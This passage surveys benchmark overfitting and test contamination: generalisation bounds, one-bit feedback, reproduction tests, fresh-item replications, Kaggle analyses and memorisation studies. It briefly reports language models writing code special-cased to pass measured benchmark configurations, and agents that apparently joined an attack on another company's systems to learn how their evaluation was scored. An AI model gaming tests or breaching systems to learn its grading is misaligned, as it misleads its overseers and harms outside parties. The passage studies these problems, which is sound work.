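The explorers set 41 new best scores. With 32-token prompts, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, in 38 of the 41 cases. The number was the same with 64 tokens. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10.

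The 5% is relative to the explorer's score, so it is a loose standard for accurate models. If the explorer's model is 94% accurate, a reproducer passes with 89.3%, although its error rate is nearly twice as high. Reproducers that received a blank prompt were 91.1% accurate on SST-2, which would have passed even against the best explorer in a later experiment, at 94.3%. The gene-expression task is a better test, because blank prompts gave 61.8% accuracy there and the corresponding explorer reached 74.9%. All four of that task's prompts passed.

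Bertran and colleagues also shortened one prompt step by step. The explorer had developed a language model with about 30 settings that differed from the defaults. Five reproducers tried each version, and their results on held-out text stayed level down to 16 tokens. The 8-token version left out the batch size and two details of the network, and performance dropped sharply. This is stronger evidence than the pass counts are that the prompts contained useful information and that the reproducers needed only a little of it.

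### The bound for a 32-token prompt

The reproducer's model depends on the validation items only through the prompt. For prompts of up to B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the number of possible prompts is at most V^(B+1), so the Occam bound gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

|validation score − population score| ≤ √( ((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt counts as about 550 bits, similar to ResNet-152. At 95% confidence, the margin is 19.6 points for 5,000 validation items and 6.2 points for 50,000. CIFAR-10 had 5,000 validation items, so under the theorem a reproducer that scores 94% on them could have a population accuracy of only about 74%. In the experiment, the gap between validation and held-out scores was much smaller than this.

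Much of this looseness comes from giving every 32-token string the same weight, including nonsense. If a language model chosen in advance could encode the prompt in 100 bits, the margin on 5,000 items would be 8.5 points. Madras and colleagues used a language model as a prior in this way for prompts about hate speech. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to build such a prior for training recipes, and ordinary language models might not assign much probability to the recipes' abbreviations.

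The guarantee covers the reproducer's model, but a developer would normally want to release the explorer's. Similar scores suggest that the explorer's success came from a method simple enough to fit in the prompt, but the theorem doesn't limit how far the explorer's score can exceed its population accuracy. For a classifier, a developer could obtain such a limit from Bazinet and colleagues' inequality by measuring how often the two models' answers differ on fresh, unlabelled items.

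### One bit per submission

The second experiment, input compression, restricts the feedback instead and gives a guarantee for the explorer's own model. After each submission, the explorer learned only whether its model had beaten the best validation score so far. This is a variant of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which also publishes a rounded score when there is a clear improvement. The explorer could make up to 50 submissions, but the run ended early if seven of them were improvements.

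The proof counts the possible sequences of answers, called transcripts:

1. Fix the training data and the explorer's random choices. Each new submission then depends only on the answers that the explorer has received so far.
2. For any transcript, someone could therefore find out which model the explorer would end up with by feeding it those answers, whatever the real scores were. That model doesn't depend on the validation items, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it.
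3. The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. The model that brings the third improvement depends on which two of the other 49 submissions also improved the score, which gives 1,176 possibilities. For the seventh improvement there are about 14 million.
4. The union bound covers all these models. Each of the seven improvements receives one seventh of the permitted failure probability, so the intervals hold for all of them together.

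If N_j is the number of possibilities for improvement j and n is the number of test items, the margin at 95% confidence is √( ln(280 N_j) / (2n) ), where 280 is 2 × 7 / 0.05. With 5,000 items, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. If the explorer had seen exact scores for all 50 submissions, counting the possible transcripts would give a margin of about 21 points.

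The developer must fix the limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements before the run, because choosing them afterwards to suit the transcript would invalidate the union bound. The theorem also requires results between 0 and 1, so it covers the five classification tasks but not the three measured by losses without an upper limit.

For pass/fail results, Bertran and colleagues tightened the intervals by using a bound based on relative entropy instead of Hoeffding's inequality. The table gives the margins for the last improvement on each task. Where an interval extends further on one side, the table gives the longer side.

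| Task | Validation items | Validation accuracy | Hoeffding margin | Tighter margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Film-review sentiment | 20,000 | 94.3% | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 4.7 points | 2.5 points |

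The margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points across all the improvements. Validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, and the differences stayed within the margins on all five tasks. In some runs the intervals for early and late models didn't overlap, which shows that the explorer made real progress.

The restriction reduced performance little, if at all. On all eight datasets, explorers that received one bit per submission did at least as well on held-out items as those that received exact scores, with three runs of each kind. Bertran and colleagues infer that the agents mostly choose between methods whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes/no answer. The problems were familiar, and Claude had already learned many good methods for them. One-bit feedback might work less well where progress depends on combining many small gains.

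Agents that see exact scores don't necessarily overfit. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran research agents on 30 machine-learning contests and gave them only their scores on a fixed set of items with hidden answers. The agents' average position against human contestants rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. When the agents instead measured their progress on data splits they chose themselves, they stayed near the 56th percentile over the same period.

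Earlier researchers had attributed such stagnation to overfitting. To test this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final solution either by its score on the items that had guided the search or by its score on untouched items. The results were nearly the same, so they blame noisy and inconsistent measurement instead. They add that real overfitting could still appear once agents have more computing power.

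One-bit answers can still leak a great deal if there are enough of them. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves that the bound for one-bit feedback can't be improved by more than a constant factor in general. The proof describes a program that can recognise which of many groups an item belongs to:

1. Take the groups in pairs. For each pair, ask whether passing the first group and failing the second gives a higher score than a neutral reference program.
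2. Build a final program that passes the better-scoring group in every pair and fails the other.

If all the groups are equally common in the population, the final program has a population pass rate of exactly 50%. Its score on the sample is higher because it passes whichever group in each pair has more items there. With 5,000 items in 1,250 groups, 625 one-bit answers inflate the score by about 14 points on average, and the upper bound on the inflation is 21 points. The cap of seven improvements in Bertran and colleagues' experiment rules out an attack this long, since raising the best score pair by pair would take hundreds of improvements.

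The count also grows if each submission returns several bits. With one bit for each of ten tasks, 50 submissions return 500 bits, and the margin on 5,000 items is 18.7 points. Allouah and Duchi found the same weakness in leaderboards that report only new records, when users can rank the models in many ways.

### Reproduction as a test for overfitting

If a high score depends on peculiarities of the validation items, an agent that has never seen those items shouldn't be able to reproduce the score from a short prompt. Bertran and colleagues tested this prediction by making overfitting easy. They gave explorers direct access to the validation items and told them to pursue the validation score above all else. Some tasks also had fewer validation items or some incorrect labels.

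The experiment covered 102 models that had set new best scores. A model counted as overfitted if its validation result was more than 10% better than its held-out result, and 38 of them were. Fresh agents with prompts of up to 128 tokens then tried to reproduce all 102. The test flagged a model if its validation result was more than 5% better than the fresh agent's.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
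| Overfitted (38) | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted (64) | 6 | 58 |

The reproducers' results tracked the explorers' held-out results rather than their inflated validation results. The test could therefore help someone who has no fresh items, because it requires only the training data, the records of the search and the original validation items.

These were severe cases, however. The explorers gained most of their advantage by training on validation items, which a reproducer without those items couldn't have done even with a much longer prompt. Overfitting through a lucky choice is harder to catch. If an explorer tries 1,000 random seeds (the numbers that determine a training run's random choices) and keeps the best, the winning seed fits easily into a prompt. The reproducer might then get the same inflated score, and the test wouldn't detect the overfitting. The Occam bound does account for such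 a choice, which takes only about 10 bits to specify.

The 5% threshold also misses small effects. A model that scores 90% on validation items and 87% on new ones would normally pass the test, although a gap of 3 points could determine a ranking.

False alarms would be a larger problem in ordinary use, where severe overfitting is probably much rarer than in this experiment. If 10 models in 1,000 were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, the test would flag all 10 and about 93 of the others.

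### Memorised items

Both of Bertran and colleagues' guarantees assume that information about the validation items can reach the final model only through the prompt or the one-bit answers. This assumption would be false if Claude had memorised some of those items during pretraining. A reproducer might then write the answers into its training program even after receiving a blank prompt. The model for that prompt would depend on the items, so neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the union bound over all prompts would apply. The one-bit proof would also fail because the models for each transcript would no longer be independent of the items.

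Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this happened. The explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best models, and the reproducers did worse when their prompts became too short. The researchers also banned pretrained networks on tasks such as ImageNet, because those networks might have learned from the validation images. They acknowledge that only datasets collected after the model's training could settle the question.

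Claude could also have learned about the validation items from published research, without memorising any answers. For several tasks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these items are a random half of a standard evaluation set that researchers have used for years. Claude has presumably read about which methods scored well on that set. Arora and Zhang forbid their referee to have this knowledge, and it affects every prompt because the reproducer already knows which methods the abbreviations refer to.

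The held-out items wouldn't reveal this problem because they are the other half of the same set, and methods that researchers had tuned to the whole set would score too well on both halves. This objection doesn't apply to the gene-expression data, which are synthetic, so the good results on that task are especially valuable.

Memorisation is a demonstrated problem for capability benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Restricting the developer to a short prompt or a one-bit answer would guarantee nothing about such a model's score on those items.

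### Benchmarks with a few hundred items

The eight datasets had at least 5,000 validation items each, while many benchmarks for agents are much smaller. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses four benchmarks of computer desktop tasks, with between 63 and 295 tasks each. The table shows the two bounds for benchmarks of different sizes at 95% confidence, calculated using Hoeffding's inequality and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

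| Items | 32-token prompt | One-bit feedback, first improvement | One-bit feedback, seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6.2 points | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 19.6 points | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 500 | 61.9 points | 7.5 points | 14.9 points |
| 295 (OSWorld) | 80.6 points | 9.8 points | 19.3 points |
| 63 (OSWorld 2.0) | over 100 (vacuous) | 21.1 points | 41.9 points |

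One-bit feedback could still give a useful certificate on 500 items, particularly for a model that passes nearly all of them, because the tighter intervals help most when the pass rate is near 100%. The prompt bound is close to useless with so few items.

The two kinds of test also differ in how people obtain the items. Bertran and colleagues divided existing datasets at random, so their validation items are a random sample from the same source as the held-out ones. The tasks in an agent benchmark usually aren't a random sample. A developer improving an agent may also lack a large training set of similar tasks, which would give them more reason to rely on the benchmark's scores.

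Gallego's experiments used even fewer items. He had three language models write programs for graphics processors, and measured the programs' speed on a handful of configurations, such as particular problem sizes. Nobody asked the models to exploit the benchmark. They produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured configurations, but 16 of these gains didn't carry over to a held-out configuration. One program was 8.1 times as fast as the starting program on the measured configurations but 10% slower on the held-out one, because the model had written a fast path just for the benchmark's case.

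The held-out configurations were deliberately different from the measured ones, so these failures reflect both overfitting and distribution shift. In two of the 16 cases, the hardware left no room for improvement on the held-out configuration. Gallego calculates that certifying a score to within 10 points after ten rounds of one-bit feedback would take about 530 randomly drawn configurations, but his worked example had three.

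## What fresh test items have shown

Bounds limit how far a score could exceed the population pass rate. To measure how far scores have exceeded it in practice, researchers run existing models on newly collected items and compare the results with the old scores.

A drop in the score can have several causes, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separate as follows:

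old score − new score = (old score − old population rate) + (old population rate − new population rate) + (new population rate − new score).

The difference between a model's scores on the old and new items combines the generalisation gap on the old items, which reuse or contamination can inflate, with distribution shift and sampling error on the new items. Evaluators observe only the total. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error because the models were fixed before anyone collected the new items. Telling the generalisation gap apart from distribution shift is much harder.

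### New images for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been reusing the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labelling instructions. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images, far more than sampling error could explain.

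The order of the models hardly changed, however, and the most accurate models tended to lose the least. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from.

A simple model in the same work shows that a harder test alone can produce this pattern. In the model, each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, s. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. Raising μ moves every classifier down the curve by the same distance, but a classifier near 100% loses fewer percentage points than one with a lower score. The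 last column of the table converts some of the published accuracies into distances along the curve.

| Benchmark | Classifier | Old images | New images | Drop | Distance along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 0.36 |
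| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 0.31 |

The two CIFAR-10 classifiers' accuracy fell by the same amount, as it would if the new images were slightly harder. The equal drops suggest little overfitting of the kind that grows as researchers reuse a test set. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, they don't rule out inflation that affects all models' scores equally.

They also showed how much the choice of images affects accuracy. For ImageNet, they asked crowd workers which candidate images showed a given object, then built three test sets from the same pool according to how often workers selected each image. They checked the labels in all three. Compared with the old images, average model accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set meant to match the old selection rates, 3.2 points lower on the set requiring a rate of at least 70%, and 2.1 points higher on the set of the most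 frequently selected images.

The attempt to match the old selection rates had a statistical flaw. Each rate was estimated from as few as ten workers, so some unclear images would have had high rates by luck, making the new set harder than intended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the rates again and corrected for the bias. Only about 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. That remainder includes any effect of reuse and of other differences between the two sets.

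### Competitions with a hidden half

Machine-learning competitions on Kaggle avoid most of the difficulty problem, because the organisers normally split one set of items at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores during the contest, and their private scores decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

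Fresh test items have shown little overfitting. One speech-recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, so the worst-case bound for adaptive reuse was vacuous. Yet the leading submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones. In another large contest, the public scores of the top 10% were about 1 point higher than their private scores.

Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large average differences. One had a split that wasn't properly random, three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items, and the fifth used brain recordings from only seven people. The researchers suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, which is 20 times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

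Under a stricter statistical test, however, public and private scores in most of the largest contests differed more often than chance alone would predict, especially among the top submissions. Some overfitting may therefore have occurred, but even a tiny effect is detectable on test sets this large.

### A lead that disappeared in new rooms

In *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) report a worse result on ALFRED, a benchmark in which an agent in simulated rooms follows written instructions, such as to put a chilled pan on a counter. Its "unseen" validation and test items take place in rooms absent from the training data, and the two sets share no rooms. The organisers keep the test solutions private and accept one submission a week.

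Kim and colleagues chose their design based on its performance in the unseen validation rooms, where it beat two strong rivals. It then did much worse than one of those rivals in the test rooms.

| Agent | Success in unseen validation rooms | Success in unseen test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' agent | 13.8% | 8.6% |
| ABP | 12.6% | 15.4% |
| LWIT | 9.7% | 8.4% |

The original lead over ABP was only about 1 point, and results for the same type of model varied by about 3 points between training runs, so losing the lead is unsurprising. A deficit of 7 points is harder to attribute to chance in training alone. ABP did better in the test rooms, so the rooms weren't simply harder. Kim and colleagues suspect that their design choices had overfitted to the validation rooms.

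The simulator has only 120 rooms, so each split contains few independent rooms, however many tasks take place in them. An agent may perform better in one small group of rooms than in another even without overfitting. The Kaggle contest with seven human subjects had the same weakness.

### Tuning every model on the test set

In October 2026, researchers measured what happens when everyone breaks the usual rule and tunes on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, studied hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They tested eight models on each of five benchmarks as follows:

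1. Divide the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train the model with 30 random combinations of hyperparameters.
3. Find the version with the best validation score and the version with the best test score.
4. Record how much higher the second version scores on the test set.
5. Repeat the procedure 30 times with new splits.

This required training 36,000 models. If the validation and test sets are the same size, the two selected versions are equally good on average in the population, so the recorded difference estimates the generalisation gap that tuning caused. The table shows this difference averaged over the eight models. The last two columns show how many models overtook a rival in average score over all 30 repetitions.

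| Benchmark | Examples available | Average inflation | Overtook when only one model tuned on the test set | Overtook when all models did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,767 | 1.8 points | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 points | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 4,076 | 1.3 points | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.6 points | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
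| CIFAR-10 (images) | 60,000 | 0.1 points | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

When all the models were tuned on the test set, only two pairs changed places, and the models in each pair were within 0.3 points of each other. The top model stayed the same on every benchmark. But a model tuned on the test set often overtook rivals tuned on validation data. Many published language and vision results come from models whose developers tuned them on the data used for the final score, so a newcomer who tunes only on validation data is at a disadvantage.

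In 35 of the 40 cases, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions. The inflation still matters, because averaging over many runs reduces random variation but does not remove the inflation. Many leaderboards show just one run of each model, and the rankings were less stable in single runs, where between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models changed places on average.

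Choosing one of 30 versions takes less than 5 bits, so information theory also predicts a small effect. The search was random, so no choice of settings depended on earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues note that methods that learn from each score could overfit more.

### Why reuse has done so little harm

The worst-case theory allows far more overfitting than researchers have found on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or Kaggle. One possible reason is that competing models make similar mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, while independent errors would have produced 62%.

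Similar models tend to have similar luck with a sample of items, so the union bound exaggerates the risk by counting each one separately. For k models fixed in advance, Mania and colleagues prove that the probability of any score being wrong by ε or more is at most

2N·exp(−nε²/2) + 2k·exp(−(nε/4) × ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − η)))).

Here N is the number of reference models needed for every model to match at least one of them on at least a share η of items. Two models match on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. The first term covers the chance that a reference model's score is off by ε/2. The second covers the chance that another model's error exceeds its reference's by ε/2, which is unlikely if the two match on most items.

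In a sharper numerical calculation with 50,000 images and a tolerance of 1 point, the ordinary union bound covers about 257,000 models at 95% confidence. Accounting for pairwise similarity between models raises that to about a million, a gain of only 2 bits. Under the stronger assumption that all models get the easy images right and make independent errors on the rest, the number is about 100 million.

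Even 100 million is small when developers choose models adaptively, because two exact scores on 50,000 images already allow 2.5 billion different histories. Another result in the same work improves the adaptive bound if a few reference models cover the whole tree of possibilities, but that condition is much stronger than the pairwise similarity the researchers measured. Similarity probably reduces overfitting in practice, although the proven effect is too small to explain all the recorded results.

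For language models, this protection is probably strongest among versions of one model, because models from different families often fail on different items, as seen in the comparison of Llama and Qwen descendants.

Feldman and colleagues offer the number of possible answers as another explanation. Suppose someone guesses at random on 50,000 questions. The number correct has a standard deviation of 112 if each question has two possible answers, but only 7 if each has 1,000, so with more possible answers the scores of random guesses reveal much less about which guesses were right. For k submissions, n questions and m possible answers per question, the largest possible inflation is of order √(k log n / (nm)), as long as k is well below n/m.

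This explanation can't account for all the evidence. Roelofs and colleagues also found little overfitting in 40 competitions scored by AUC, a measure normally used for questions with two possible answers. Prior knowledge also weakens the protection, because if a developer's model usually has the right answer among its top two guesses, choosing between them is close to a yes/no test. Multiple-choice tests with four options therefore offer little protection. Open-ended questions offer more protection against blind guessing, but not against Allouah and Duchi's method of combining two models.

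A further possibility is that developers use only part of the feedback they receive. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe an analyst who gradually forgets earlier results, with the influence of each old score shrinking by a factor λ in every round. After t rounds with d scores in each, the error is at most of order

√(K × d × log t / n), where K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ).

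K acts as an effective number of adaptive rounds. It is 1 if the influence halves each time, 22 if it falls by 10%, and 458 if it falls by 1%. For any fixed λ below 1, the error grows slowly with the number of submissions. The researchers prove a similar result for analysts who rely mainly on their first impressions, provided the organiser adds noise to the scores.

Nobody can apply these formulas without knowing λ for real developers. The idea that developers forget seems a poor fit for an AI agent that keeps a complete log of its scores. A leaderboard with ten task scores also makes d ten times larger. The related idea that developers act only on clear improvements has better support for agents, since Bertran and colleagues' agents did just as well with one-bit feedback. Successful methods may also have short descriptions, which would limit overfitting regardless of how the developer found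 them.

### When the items enter the training data

All these explanations assume that information about the items reaches the model through scores. With contamination, the model learns from the items themselves. An answer key for 500 four-option questions contains 1,000 bits, so a developer who receives one bit per submission needs at least 1,000 submissions to learn all of it, but one web page can contain the whole key.

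The difference affects the theory as well as the likely size of the error. An organiser can count the bits in the published scores but not those in the training data, which may include any number of test items, repeated many times and with worked solutions. Even if the model retained only the 1,000-bit answer key, the Occam margin on 500 items would be 83.5 points. Similarity between models doesn't help either, because several developers may have trained on the same web page.

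According to *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), a version of GPT-2 trained on benchmark data scored 96.2% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the HELM Lite leaderboard. GPT-2 was released in 2019 and is far weaker than the models it beat.

*CoEval* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on 100 new ones.

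| Model | 200 public questions | 100 new questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before the extra training | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 points |
| Small model after memorising the public questions | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |

The small model did worse on the new questions even before it had memorised anything, so they were probably harder for it. Subtracting that difference leaves a gap of about 16 points due to memorisation, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points at 95% confidence because there were only 100 new questions. The training also raised accuracy on the new questions by 21 points, so a contaminated model may have learned something useful from the test questions it saw, even though its score on them is too high.

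### Fresh mathematics problems

The best-known early comparison is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The problems were written to match GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, while the leading models showed almost no drop. People solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the drops. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems.

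Later studies have used harder problems but far fewer of them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics contests soon after the organisers released the problems. It compared the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a contest for US school students, and HMMT, a less prominent one. Each edition had 30 problems.

Human contestants' results were used to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. If a score of 60% one year earns a contestant the same rank as 50% the next, a model's score should also fall by about 10 points. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gaps on HMMT were much smaller, possibly because fewer copies of its problems had entered training data.

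But the sampling error is large. If a model reliably solves half of such problems and fails the rest, its score has a standard error of 9 percentage points on 30 problems, and the difference between its scores on two editions has a standard error of 13 points. MathArena reports narrower intervals because it treats four attempts at each problem as independent, which ignores most of the uncertainty about which problems the contest happened to include.

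Many models showed the same pattern, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty because they all attempted the same 60 problems. The 2024 problems may have suited language models unusually well without being easier for people. The comparison between models is more convincing because QwQ-Preview-32B had a much larger discrepancy than other models on the same problems.

Another study found a large drop but attributed most of it to difficulty. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested one model, with training data up to July 2024, on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and on the 30 problems from 2025. The model's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 36.7%. An exact binomial interval for the new score runs from about 20% to 56%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

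The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems but only 36.7% of the new ones. When it finished, it was right 90.3% of the time on old problems and every time on new ones. When it didn't finish on old problems, it still gave the right answer 6.6% of the time, which the researchers suspect was due to memorisation. Those answers account for only about 2.5 points of the 22-point drop in accuracy. But memory could also help a model finish its reasoning on a familiar problem, so the lower completion rate doesn't prove that the new problems were harder.

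Results for written proofs are mixed as well. According to *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on problems from before its training cutoff. All the models tested did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but on some other contests they showed no consistent advantage or did worse on the older problems. Contamination alone wouldn't make older problems harder, so differences between contests must also matter. Only 29 problems were recent enough to be uncontaminated for all three models.

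### Dated problems and signs of exposure

LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming. It collects problems from competition websites and records their release dates, so evaluators can use only those published after a model's training cutoff. *SOD* (2026) used a version with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. If the problems were spread evenly over that period, about 260 would have been published after an October 2024 cutoff, and Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 8.4 points. This version contains no problems new enough to test a model with a cutoff after April 2025.

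If a model's accuracy falls on problems published after its training cutoff, testing models with different cutoffs on the same problems helps to separate contamination from difficulty, because a change in difficulty would affect all of them. On SWE-bench, models' ability to reproduce the original fixes proves that they were exposed to those fixes, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores.

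Recently released problems may not be new. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, though most of these were easy and the researchers think the overall results were unaffected. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) also warns that recent publication alone doesn't make a test set free of overlap with training data, and that such overlap affects models unequally but doesn't always change their ranking.

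Researchers look for indirect signs that models have seen test items because most leading developers don't publish their training data, as *Test of Time* (2025) points out. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test items and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess them. All three guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated items. This suggests that the models had seen the existing items in training, although some hidden parts may be predictable from the way the question is written.

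Rewording old items takes less work than writing new ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording changed accuracy on six benchmarks but left the models' ranking largely the same. A drop after rewording could mean that a model had memorised the original text or that it is sensitive to phrasing. Stable accuracy doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model that remembers a solution may recognise the reworded problem.

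### Keeping items private

Dated items lose their value as newer models train on them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the team behind MathArena had retired many of its benchmarks, including one based on a 2026 contest, because of high scores and concerns about contamination. A private test set can last longer. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes its leaderboard and some sample items but withholds the test itself. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends holding back some items and warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

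Keeping test items private makes results harder to check, and a benchmark's owner may give some companies more access than others. Private items can also leak during testing. Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k problems to commercial providers' servers, so they kept a few extra problems out of the main test in case the others leaked. Evaluators who test agents also assume that the grading material stays secret. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that supposedly isolated agents had joined an attack on another company's systems, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored.

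A benchmark's makers can avoid most of the uncertainty about difficulty by writing all the items together and randomly choosing half to keep private. A model's score on the public half minus its score on the private half then estimates the effect of exposure, because both halves come from the same population. Recht and colleagues would have preferred this design but knew of no hidden half for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For a model with a pass rate near 50%, measuring the difference to within 3 points at 95% confidence takes about 2,100 items in each half.
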